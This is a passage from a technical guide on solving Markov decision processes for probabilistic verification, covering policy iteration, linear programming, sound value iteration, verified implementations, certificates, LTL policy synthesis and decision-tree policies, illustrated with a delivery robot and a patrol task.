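Policy iteration makes use of the fact that a finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. It improves one step by step:

1. Pick any memoryless deterministic policy.
2. Compute the value of every state in its induced chain.
3. In each state, use these values to compare the available actions, and switch if another action is strictly better than the current one.
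4. Stop if no state has switched. Otherwise go back to step 2.

When the algorithm starts from "always short", step 2 gives 0.889. With that value for turning back, the long route gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.889 ≈ 0.927, so the algorithm switches to "always long". This policy has the value 0.962. The short route would now give only 0.896, so the algorithm stops. No policy can recur, because each new one is strictly better than the last.

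The word "strictly" in step 3 rules out switching between tied actions. Once the robot's policy at the locked door is to enter the code, waiting also scores 0.5, so switching on a tie could return the robot to waiting forever.

For Markov chains, step 2 is a system of linear equations with no maximum. Gaussian elimination solves it directly, but needs on the order of N³ operations for N states, or 10¹⁸ for a million states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that tools therefore often use iterative methods such as Gauss–Seidel.

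Linear programming is a general technique for minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. For the maximum reachability probability, the program has one variable for each state and one constraint for each action available in an open state:

minimise Σₛ x(s)

subject to x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every open state s and every action a available in s,

with 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1, and x(s) fixed at 1 or 0 where the graph searches have settled it. Each constraint requires the value of a state to be at least what one action achieves. Minimising then removes any excess and leaves the least solution. For the delivery robot the two constraints are x ≥ 0.8 + 0.1x and x ≥ 0.5 + 0.48x, or x ≥ 0.889 and x ≥ 0.962, so the answer is 0.962. For the minimum probability, the program maximises the sum and the constraints use ≤. For expected rewards, r(s, a) joins the right-hand side.

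The graph searches save time, but the linear program for the minimum also needs them to give the correct answer. At the locked door, the program's constraints are p ≤ p and p ≤ 0.5, so maximising p gives 0.5. The true minimum is 0, because the robot can wait forever. Policy iteration that starts from "enter the code" stops at the same wrong value. Both methods are correct if the search for states with minimum probability 0 has run first.

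Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a survey first published in 1995, interpret the dual as a flow through the model. For the delivery robot, let u and v be the expected numbers of short and long attempts. The dual is

maximise 0.8u + 0.5v subject to u + v = 1 + 0.1u + 0.48v and u, v ≥ 0.

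The constraint balances the flow at the start by requiring total attempts to equal the first attempt plus those that follow a return. "Always short" gives u = 1.111 and v = 0, and "always long" gives u = 0 and v = 1.923. A mixture of the two is a randomised policy that takes the short route with probability u/(u + v).

### Doing without a discount factor

Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all come from fields that usually discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, typically multiplies a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Discounting has the same effect as stopping the run with probability 1 − γ at every step.

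A verifier cannot add discounting without changing the question, because a crash on the thousandth trip matters as much as one on the first. Discounting can also reverse a choice between policies. If the delivery robot receives γᵗ for a delivery on attempt t, the short route has value 0.8γ/(1 − 0.1γ) and the long route 0.5γ/(1 − 0.48γ). At γ = 0.8 these are 0.696 and 0.649. The short route has the higher value for every γ below about 0.898, even though "always short" crashes nearly three times as often as "always long".

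Discounting makes each update a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. The equations then have exactly one solution, and value iteration approaches it from any starting point at a known rate. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 688 updates with γ = 0.99, and about ten times as many with γ = 0.999.

Without discounting, the update never increases such differences, but it may not shrink them. At the locked door, it leaves both p = 0.6 and p = 1 unchanged. Merging end components makes the solution unique, but convergence can still be extremely slow.

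### How long the computation can take

Hartmanns and colleagues describe a small Markov chain that is hard for value iteration. From the start, the run enters one of two corridors, each with probability 1/2. Each later step moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. One corridor ends in the target and the other in a dead end, both n steps from the start. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the target is 1/2. But value iteration's estimate for the start stays at 0 until the nth update, when it rises to 2⁻ⁿ. The number of updates needed to get near 1/2 grows roughly as 2ⁿ, although the chain has only 2n + 1 states.

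Policy iteration would need just one evaluation here, because a Markov chain has only one policy, but it can need many rounds on an MDP. The version above, which switches all improvable states at once, goes back to Ronald Howard in 1960, and for decades nobody knew whether it could take exponentially many rounds. According to *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026), Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can for long-run average rewards, and Hollanders and colleagues showed the same for discounted rewards in 2012, both using models with random transitions. Zhong and Ye proved that exponentially many rounds can occur even when every action has only one possible outcome and no state has more than two actions. In their models, the policy's choices encode a binary number, and policy iteration goes through the numbers in counting order.

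The order of the switches can increase or decrease the number of rounds exponentially. On deterministic models, George Dantzig's rule, which switches only the state with the largest improvement, needs a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. A rule that always switches the lowest-numbered improvable state can need exponentially many. Littman and colleagues describe a family of N-state MDPs, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, on which this rule steps through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies. With 40 states that is 262,144 policies, even though the first and last differ in only one state.

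Linear programming avoids the exponential worst case, since Khachiyan (1979) and Karmarkar (1984) gave polynomial-time algorithms for it. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that extra bits in the input increase the number of arithmetic operations in these algorithms as well as the time each operation takes. Rewriting a probability of 0.1 as 0.1000000001 can therefore raise the bound on the number of operations, even though the model has the same states and actions. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, which for an MDP means states and actions. Intermediate numbers must also stay reasonably short.

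In 2005, Ye found a strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor, but it did not cover the undiscounted problems of verification. Whether linear programming in general had such an algorithm was one of the problems Stephen Smale listed for the 21st century. On 20 October 2026, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, still described it as an outstanding open question. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI settled it on 24 November by publishing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, among a set of AI-driven results.

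This result applies directly to MDPs because, as Littman and colleagues had pointed out long before, an MDP can be written as a linear program of about the same size. This includes reachability probabilities and undiscounted expected rewards, since the graph searches depend only on which probabilities are positive.

Parallel hardware is a less promising way around the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving MDPs is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers consider unlikely.

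These bounds do not determine which method is fastest on a typical model. Littman and colleagues found the polynomial-time linear programming algorithms of their day too slow for practical use. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that most probabilistic model checkers use value iteration, despite its exponential worst case, because it scales better to large models.

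## When a computed probability can be trusted

Value iteration approaches the true values but usually never reaches them, so a model checker needs a stopping rule. The traditional rule is to stop once an update changes every estimate by less than a threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. This threshold limits only the size of the last change, and the error in the result can be millions of times larger than that change.

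### Small changes and large errors

Suppose that at each step, a run in some state reaches the goal with probability 10⁻⁷, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. By symmetry, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first update gives 10⁻⁷. This change is below the stopping threshold, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷.

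A relative threshold, which compares the change with the estimate, helps only a little. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program stops after about 912,000 updates, with an estimate near 0.083. Getting within 10⁻⁶ of the true value would take about 66 million updates.

If every update multiplies the error by a factor c, the remaining error is c/(1 − c) times the last change. For the delivery robot, c is 0.48 from the second update on, so the remaining error is slightly smaller than the last change and the rule works. For the slow state, c is 0.9999998, and the remaining error is about five million times the last change.

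Established tools have made this error. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, on a small MDP whose maximum reachability probability is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, they returned 0.7497, which is off by 30,000 times the threshold.

The rule lasted because it usually works. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies to keep the true error within the threshold. But the output looks the same when the error exceeds the threshold. A sound algorithm always gives an answer within the stated error of the true value, and there are now several ways to build one.

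### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege proposed running value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The lower estimates start at 0 in every open state and the upper estimates at 1. Updates preserve the order between estimates and true values, so the true value always lies between the two. For the delivery robot's maximum probability of delivery, 0.962, the first updates give:

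| Update | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.970 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.966 | 0.041 |

Once the gap is below 2 × 10⁻⁶, the midpoint is within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. That takes 17 updates here. For the slow state, the first update gives the interval from 0.0000001 to 0.9999999, which is correct but too wide to be useful, so the program continues.

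End components can prevent the lower and upper bounds from ever converging. In the locked-door example from the previous section, the lower bound is 0.5 after one update, but waiting keeps the upper bound at 1. The interval still contains the true probability, but the program never finishes. Model checkers therefore merge each maximal end component into a single state first. In the example, this removes the "wait" action, and both bounds are 0.5 after one update.

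After merging, interval iteration always terminates if the arithmetic is exact. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) give a machine-checked proof of a bound on the number of updates. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of ending the run from any state. After i × I updates, the gap is at most (1 − η^I)^i. For the delivery robot, η is 0.02 and I is 1, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10⁻⁶ after 684 updates, though 18 are enough. The bound is similarly loose on most models.

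Interval iteration takes extra work for expected rewards because they have no obvious upper bound to start from. In 2017 Baier, Klein and colleagues published a method that uses the model's graph to bound how often a run visits each state on average, then uses those bounds to bound the expected total reward. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, the resulting starting values tend to be so high that interval iteration needs many updates to bring them down.

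### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 updates on the example whose true value is 0.75. Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, gets tighter bounds by also tracking how many runs are still undecided.

On a Markov chain, let R(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps, and U(s) the probability that the run is still in an open state after k steps. The true value x(s) is R(s) plus U(s) times an average of the values of open states. Suppose m is the open state with the largest value. Then that average is at most x(m), so

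x(m) ≤ R(m) + U(m) · x(m), and therefore x(m) ≤ R(m) / (1 − U(m)).

Because state m is unknown, the program takes the largest ratio R/(1 − U) over all open states as an upper bound on their values. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound. For the slow state, one step gives R = 10⁻⁷ and 1 − U = 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the ratio is 0.5. A single update therefore solves a problem that takes interval iteration tens of millions of updates.

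With several open states, the ratios differ and the bounds take longer to meet. The robot with the wearing battery is an example. If it always takes the long route, it delivers with probability 0.873:

| Updates | Interval iteration | Sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 to 0.980 | 0.777 to 0.962 |
| 2 | 0.740 to 0.970 | 0.873 to 0.962 |
| 3 | 0.809 to 0.920 | 0.873 to 0.910 |

The method also works for MDPs, where it also requires merged end components, and for expected rewards, where it needs no starting upper bound. It converges because the share of undecided runs tends to 0. Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration, much less than one might expect from the slow state.

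### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski start from the observation that ordinary value iteration is usually right and only lacks a proof. Their method, optimistic value iteration, adds one:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until the changes are small. The result is a lower bound.
2. Add a small margin to get a guess at an upper bound.
3. Update the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound and the program stops.
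4. If all the values rise, or the guess drops below the lower bound, reject the guess and go back to step 1 with a smaller threshold. If some values rise and others fall, keep updating.

Step 3 proves that the guess is an upper bound on the true value because updates preserve order. The lower estimates start below the guess, so if an update doesn't raise the guess, repeated updates can't lift the estimates above it, and the true value is the limit of those estimates.

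With the threshold and margin both set to 0.05, value iteration on the delivery robot stops after the third update at 0.924, and adding the margin gives a guess of 0.974. Updating the guess lowers it to 0.968, so the true value lies between 0.924 and 0.974. For the slow state and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the first guess is 0.0000011. One extra update raises it to 0.0000012, revealing the failure that the old stopping rule missed, so the program rejects the guess and continues.

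A guess that optimistic value iteration confirms is correct even if the model has end components, and Hartmanns and Kaminski present not having to merge them as an advantage of the method. In later experiments, however, Hartmanns and colleagues found several models with end components on which the method finished only after these were merged. Even without end components, a difficult model can need many retries, and the method may then be slower than interval iteration.

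### Exact answers

A program can avoid approximation by calculating with fractions. Plain value iteration suits this poorly because the fractions get longer with every update. After k updates of the slow state, the exact estimate has about 7k decimal places and still does not equal 0.5.

Policy iteration works better with fractions. It solves the linear equations of each induced chain exactly and reaches the true value after finitely many policies. Rational search starts from an ordinary floating-point estimate, rounds it to a nearby simple fraction and checks whether that fraction solves the Bellman equations. For the delivery robot, an estimate of 0.9615 rounds to 25/26. Since 1/2 + 12/25 × 25/26 = 25/26 and the short route gives less, 25/26 is the exact maximum. If the check fails, the search improves the estimate and tries again. The check identifies the true value only if the equations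 have a single solution. In the locked-door example, every fraction from 1/2 to 1 would pass, so rational search also depends on merging end components.

### How often tools give wrong answers

Hartmanns and colleagues tested how these methods behave in practice, using Storm and mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset. They also built a family of MDPs on which most of the methods fail. These MDPs extend the two-corridor chain from the previous section, where a run needs n forward steps in a row to reach the target or the dead end. Each one adds a second action everywhere, a jump that goes straight to the target or the dead end with probability 1/2 each.

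Jumping at once wins with probability 1/2. The best policy keeps walking and jumps only in the last state before the dead end. It wins twice as often as it loses, so the maximum probability is 2/3. The mirror image of this policy gives the minimum, 1/3. But a walk rarely reaches the end of a corridor, so the advantage of walking over jumping at the start shrinks roughly as 2⁻ⁿ, and any method that ignores small enough differences will miss it.

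For n = 20, naive value iteration, which uses the traditional stopping rule, returned 0.247 and 0.500 in both tools instead of 1/3 and 2/3. Storm's floating-point policy iteration was correct up to n = 20 and then returned about 1/2 for both probabilities. All nine floating-point linear-programming solvers failed as n grew. Three commercial solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and COPT, were correct only up to n = 18, and the most robust solver, SoPlex, up to n = 34. Gurobi at its default settings therefore gives a wrong answer on an MDP with only 39 states. The sound variants of value iteration stayed correct but took too long for larger n, and Storm's exact mode was correct but slower.

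Linear-programming solvers fail here because they accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Tightening the tolerance of Gurobi or the open-source solver HiGHS from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ raised the largest n solved correctly from 18 to 28. This is roughly the expected increase if the relevant differences halve with each extra step. No tolerance works for every model, and users can't easily tell which one their model needs.

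The family is artificial, so the results on ordinary models matter more. The guide reports these for 80 benchmark instances, chosen to be varied and neither trivial nor impractically hard. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. An answer counted as wrong if its relative error exceeded 10⁻³, which is lenient because value iteration ran with a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Tool | Solved | Wrong | No result |
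|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Naive value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming (Gurobi) | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming (HiGHS) | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Exact policy iteration | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Exact rational search | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
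| Exact linear programming (SoPlex) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Naive value iteration was wrong on 6% to 9% of the instances. Reference values exist for only 71 of the 80 instances, so the number of wrong answers could be higher. Naive value iteration was the fastest method in Storm, but the sound variants solved more instances correctly and took surprisingly little extra time, while exact methods took much longer.

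The supposedly sound methods in mcsta also gave wrong answers, with 2 from optimistic value iteration, 12 from interval iteration and 13 from sound value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues believe that bugs in mcsta's code for merging end components explain at least part of this. Proving that an algorithm is sound does not rule out such bugs in its implementation.

The accuracy of policy iteration depends on the equation solver used to evaluate each policy. With most of Storm's iterative equation solvers, policy iteration gave between 3 and 10 wrong answers. It gave none with optimistic value iteration or with LU decomposition, a direct method.

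Hartmanns and colleagues also prove that an evaluation error of at most ε can lead to a much larger error in the final result. In their example, with numbers chosen here to match the slow state, a player at the start has two choices. The player can take a gamble that wins with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses, or enter a lottery that wins with probability 10⁻⁷, loses with the same probability and otherwise returns the player to the start. Entering the lottery every time wins with probability 0.5. But if the current policy is to gamble, entering the lottery once and then gambling wins with probability only 0.10000008. Suppose the solver is accurate to 10⁻⁶ and returns 0.1000005 for the gamble. The lottery then looks worse, so policy iteration keeps the gamble and stops with an error of 0.4.

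Exact evaluation removes the problem, as does computing an interval for each action's value and stopping only when one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound.

### Choosing a method

The guide generally recommends value iteration, preferably the optimistic variant, as the default. Linear programming has better worst-case complexity, but it was almost always slower, even with commercial solvers and tuned settings. No method was best on every model, and picking the fastest for each instance would have saved a lot of time.

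If one model is the bottleneck, Hartmanns and colleagues suggest trying four configurations, which they selected for speed: naive value iteration in Storm with end components merged and the model split into groups of states, policy iteration with an iterative solver, naive value iteration in mcsta after removing inessential states, and interval iteration in mcsta. The first three have no error guarantee and the fourth gave 12 wrong answers, so it would be wise to confirm a safety-critical result with a sound or exact method.

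The default also fails on some realistic problems. The guide includes 200 instances from a runtime-monitoring application, where the task is to compute the risk of continuing to operate a system given what its sensors have reported. This risk is a conditional probability, so the models contain many transitions back to the initial state, like the corridors. Value iteration was wrong on many of these instances, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better.

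Several familiar optimisations had mixed effects. Solving groups of states separately usually helped, as did starting policy iteration or linear programming from a quick run of value iteration. The graph searches for states with probability 0 or 1 consistently slowed mcsta on some instances, although other parts of the computation may need them for correctness. Numbering the states randomly made value iteration two to eight times slower. The guide therefore warns researchers against ranking algorithms on small or uniform benchmark sets, and recommends repeating close comparisons on different hardware. It also urges caution about model checkers that run inside another program, because if that program transforms the model first, an apparent improvement may arise only because one transformation happens to suit the default algorithm.

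### Rounding errors and verified code

Even a correctly implemented sound algorithm can produce a false bound if the computer rounds in the wrong direction. Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits and cannot represent 0.1 exactly. By default, the processor rounds each result to the nearest available number. This can push a lower bound above the true value or an upper bound below it.

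To prevent this, the program can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which modern processors support directly. The true value then stays inside the interval, but the interval may stop shrinking too early. If the slow state had probabilities of 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 10⁻⁷, the chance of staying there would round up to exactly 1, and the upper bound would never fall. The program could not reach the requested precision, but it would not report a wrong answer.

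Kohlen and colleagues verified an implementation of interval iteration that rounds in this way. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every proof step. They first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers, then replaced the real numbers with floating-point bounds and the abstract steps with efficient code. At each stage, they proved that the change preserved correctness. This produced a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code. Their final theorem states that, for every well-formed input, the program's two outputs enclose the true minimum or maximum reachability probability in every state. The theorem doesn't guarantee a narrow interval. A limit on updates ensures that the program stops.

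Earlier verified programs for MDPs used unlimited-precision arithmetic and could not compete with ordinary tools. Kohlen and colleagues ran this one inside mcsta on 49 instances with between one million and 100 million states, and its running times matched those of two unverified versions of interval iteration. No run reached the ten-minute limit, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds always shrank below 10⁻⁶. The program used about 20% more memory than mcsta's standard version.

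The work also found gaps in earlier publications. Haddad and Monmege left out the details of one step in their original argument, and Kohlen and colleagues supplied a more precise proof. They also note that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains a small omission, which ordinary testing could easily have missed because it affects only one of the 78 models in the standard benchmark set.

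### Certificates

Verifying a whole model checker is a lot of work, and every improvement to the code requires new proofs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative in which the model checker can remain unverified but must output a certificate with each answer. A small verified program then checks the certificate.

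A certificate for an upper bound on a reachability probability is a list with one value per state. The checker applies a single update and accepts if no value rises, as in optimistic value iteration. For the delivery robot, 0.97 is a valid certificate because the update lowers it to 0.9656. The check doesn't depend on how the model checker found the values.

Lower bounds are harder because the reverse test, that no value falls, can accept a false claim. At the locked door, the false claim "at least 0.9" passes because waiting preserves 0.9. The certificate for a maximum probability therefore also gives each state a rank, which bounds the number of steps to the target using actions that support the claimed value. Each state's rank must be at least one more than the lowest rank that such an action can reach, and a state with a positive claimed value must have a finite rank. At the door, only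 waiting supports 0.9, and it leads back to the door. The door's rank would have to be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number, so the checker rejects the claim. For 0.5, entering the code also supports the value and can lead to the target in one step, so the door gets rank 1 and the claim passes.

Chatterjee and colleagues give similar certificates for minimum probabilities and expected rewards in any finite MDP, including those with end components. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that an accepted certificate implies the claimed bound. The checker uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

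This strictness makes certificates harder to produce. Ordinary floating-point interval iteration often fails, because a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁷ in one state can break the condition that no value rises. Rounding in the safe direction and smoothing both help. Smoothing makes each new estimate a weighted average of the old estimate and the usual update. Exact policy iteration always gives valid certificates if it finishes.

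The tests covered all 366 suitable instances of the standard benchmark set, plus further models chosen because they contain end components. Exact policy iteration or the best variant of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. (The paper reports 71 added models, which would make the total 437.) The tests produced the first formal certification of the benchmark set's reference results, which other researchers use to check that their tools are correct.

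Producing a certificate took up to about twice as long as plain model checking for exact policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time for exact policy iteration and caused some more runs to exceed their limits. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files. Above ten million states, producing the certificate usually took too long. The verified interval iteration of Kohlen and colleagues handles larger models, but it covers only reachability probabilities, whereas certificates also cover expected rewards and can come from any algorithm.

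As of 2025, both approaches left parts of the tool chain unverified. In mcsta, these included the code that reads the model description and builds the MDP, the conversion of its probabilities to floating-point numbers, and the merging of end components. A verified program existed for finding the end components, but not yet for the whole merging step. The certificate checker doesn't depend on merging, since it checks the original MDP. But it receives that MDP as a file from Storm, and nobody had verified the programs that construct, export and read it. If Storm misread the description and gave the robot's long route a crash probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the checker could accept a valid certificate for an MDP that doesn't match the description.

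## Synthesising a policy for a temporal-logic goal

A model checker that computes a maximum probability can also output a policy that attains it. For reachability, a memoryless deterministic policy is enough, so the output is a table with one action per state. Storm records this table only on request, because doing so takes extra time.

Once we have the policy, we can check the Markov chain it induces against other properties. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) does this for Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven arrives. A die decides most moves, but one of its faces lets the player choose the fruit. The best policy wins with probability 0.631. Under this policy, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, whereas a policy that aims only for the cherries achieves 0.912.

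For many LTL goals, one action per state is not enough, because the right action depends on what the run has already done.

### A patrol task, step by step

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, open off a hallway. A robot starts in the hallway and must visit A and B, in either order, without ever entering C. In LTL the goal is F A ∧ F B ∧ G ¬C.

| Place | Action | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | go to A | A 0.9, C 0.1 |
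| Hallway | go to B | B 0.8, C 0.2 |
| A | stay | A 1 |
| A | leave | hallway 1 |
| B | stay | B 1 |
| B | leave | hallway 0.95, C 0.05 |

A robot that enters C cannot get out. Every memoryless deterministic policy succeeds with probability 0, because it always heads for the same room from the hallway. The best randomised memoryless policy heads for A with probability 0.76 each time it is in the hallway, always leaves A and always stays in B. It succeeds with probability 0.416.

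The standard method, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, finds a better policy by turning the LTL goal into a reachability problem:

1. **Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton.** The automaton reads the labels along a run and always has exactly one next state. For the patrol it needs five states: "none", "A", "B" and "both" for the rooms visited so far, and "failed" once the robot has entered C. A Rabin automaton also has a list of pairs of state sets (L, K). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. Here one pair is enough, with L = {failed} and K = {both}.
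2. **Form the product with the MDP.** A product state combines a place with an automaton state, such as (hallway, A). The actions and probabilities come from the MDP, and the automaton state follows from the label of the new place. The robot can reach nine of the 20 combinations.
3. **Find the accepting end components.** An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from L and at least one from K. Staying in A or B after visiting both rooms gives two accepting end components. Staying in A before visiting B gives one that does not accept.
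4. **Maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component,** using any of the methods for reachability.

The reduction works because, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever almost surely form an end component. A run that satisfies the formula therefore almost surely ends up in an accepting end component. Conversely, a policy that has reached an accepting end component can keep visiting all of its states, which satisfies the formula with probability 1.

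In the hallway, the fourth step gives these probabilities of success:

| Visited so far | Go to A | Go to B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684 |
| A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684 |

The best policy visits A first, then B, and stays there, succeeding with probability 0.72. It is memoryless on the product because (hallway, none) and (hallway, A) are different states. Following it on the original MDP requires memory, so the robot tracks the automaton state as it moves and looks up its action from that state and its current place. The same argument shows that every LTL goal has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses finite memory.

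Some LTL goals need no memory beyond the current state. In a grid example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot must avoid a hazard and visit a goal square infinitely often. The maximum probability of doing both is 0.1, and a memoryless policy attains it. To find a minimum probability, the checker maximises the probability of the negated formula and subtracts the result from 1.

### Why the automaton must not guess

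Ordinary model checkers use nondeterministic automata, which can be much smaller than deterministic ones. In a product with an MDP, however, the policy has to make the automaton's choices, and may have to make them too early. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the robot to A or B, and the goal is "the next room is A or B". A nondeterministic automaton could have two branches, one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The goal is certain to hold, but the policy must pick a branch before the coin lands, so the product gives a probability of only 1/2.

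A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton allows some choice without this error. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues build one directly from the formula in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. Its first part guesses which "always" subformulas will eventually hold forever, and its deterministic second part checks the guess. In a suitable construction, the policy can delay the guess until the run has settled into an end component where the guess is certain to be right. Not every limit-deterministic automaton allows this, so *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls one "suitable" only if its product with an MDP gives the correct maximum probability.

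### The cost of a longer formula

An automaton for visiting n rooms in any order while avoiding C needs 2ⁿ + 1 states, because it has to track which rooms the robot has visited. For ten rooms that is 1,025 states, and the product with a model of a building with 10,000 positions could have about ten million. Prescribing the order reduces the automaton to 12 states but may rule out the best route.

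Other formulas cause the doubly exponential growth that makes the problem 2EXPTIME-complete. Restricting the logic does not necessarily lower this complexity. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) shows that the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even for a small fragment built from "eventually" operators, and even when one only asks whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

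The translation used to fail on quite short formulas. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes a fairness condition that PRISM's methods from about a decade earlier translated into an automaton with four states. Two such conditions together produced more than 10,000 states, and the translation for three did not finish within a week. Newer translators, which both PRISM and Storm can use, scale about as well as translators for nondeterministic automata.

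An automaton's acceptance condition affects how much computation the third step needs, so the smallest automaton is not always the best choice. According to *Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (2013), Muller automata can be smaller than Rabin automata, but solving the resulting product would take too much computation. The paper proposes a more general form of Rabin pair as a compromise. In *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský extend PRISM to support limit-deterministic automata, whose smaller size and special structure speed up the analysis.

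### Policies small enough to read

A policy table has a row for every state of the model or product. Engineers cannot review a table with a million rows, and it may not fit on the chip that has to run it. A synthesis tool produced a 418 MB table with 300,000 lines for a cruise control that must never hit the car in front.

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2021) converts such tables into decision trees. An inner node tests the state, for example whether the front car is faster than some speed, and a leaf gives the allowed actions. If all the states under consideration have the same allowed actions, the algorithm creates a leaf. Otherwise it chooses a test that separates the actions well, splits the states and repeats the procedure on each side. The tree reproduces the table for every state rather than generalising from examples, as decision trees in machine learning do, so the verified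 guarantees still hold. If the policy has memory, the memory setting becomes one more variable to test.

For the cruise control, this gave a tree with 987 nodes. The table allows several safe actions in many states, and keeping only one of them per leaf reduced the tree to 3 nodes. The smaller tree is safe, but it just slows the car to its minimum speed, whereas the design also called for staying close to the car in front. Using tests derived from the equations of motion, the researchers obtained an 11-node tree that keeps every safe action and was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model.

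Dropping actions can also break a reachability guarantee, for example if the only action left is to wait at a locked door. But it makes trees much smaller. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) used this technique in *dtControl* to represent the policies of five out of ten case studies with fewer than ten decision nodes each.

A policy computed by a model checker may have no short description, because the checker picks arbitrarily among equally good actions. Instead of compressing a given policy, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the best policy among all trees up to a given depth. In their maze example, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, which may be worth accepting for a policy that fits on a few lines.

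The program dtPAYNT, based on the synthesis tool PAYNT, starts with the set of all decision trees of a certain shape. It computes an optimal policy for an MDP that allows everything those trees can do, and possibly more. If even this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the whole set. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether some tree in the set represents the policy. If none does, the program splits the set in two and continues with each half.

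On one benchmark with a million states, dtControl needed 393,000 decision nodes to represent the optimal policy it was given. dtPAYNT found an equally good policy that needs none, because it takes one particular action wherever that action is available and chooses at random elsewhere. But dtPAYNT is much slower. In the main comparison it usually ran until its 20-minute limit, while dtControl took less than two seconds per model. dtPAYNT also did poorly on models that need deep trees. It can also shrink an existing tree piece by piece. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it reduced dtControl's tree from 236 nodes to 22 in half an hour, with a loss of 1%.

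That percentage is measured on a scale where a uniformly random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, so a high score could still come with a substantial loss of safety. If a random policy crashed with probability 0.5 and the best one with probability 0.01, a score of 0.99 would correspond to a crash probability of 0.0149, almost 50% higher than the optimum. The small tree therefore needs its own check against the original requirement.

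The choice of tests also matters. For Orchard, Volk and colleagues first obtained a tree with 15 layers. To get a small one, they had to both add tests of which fruit has the most pieces left and use PAYNT to search for a policy. Within a minute, PAYNT found a small tree that picks the most plentiful fruit and breaks ties in a fixed order.

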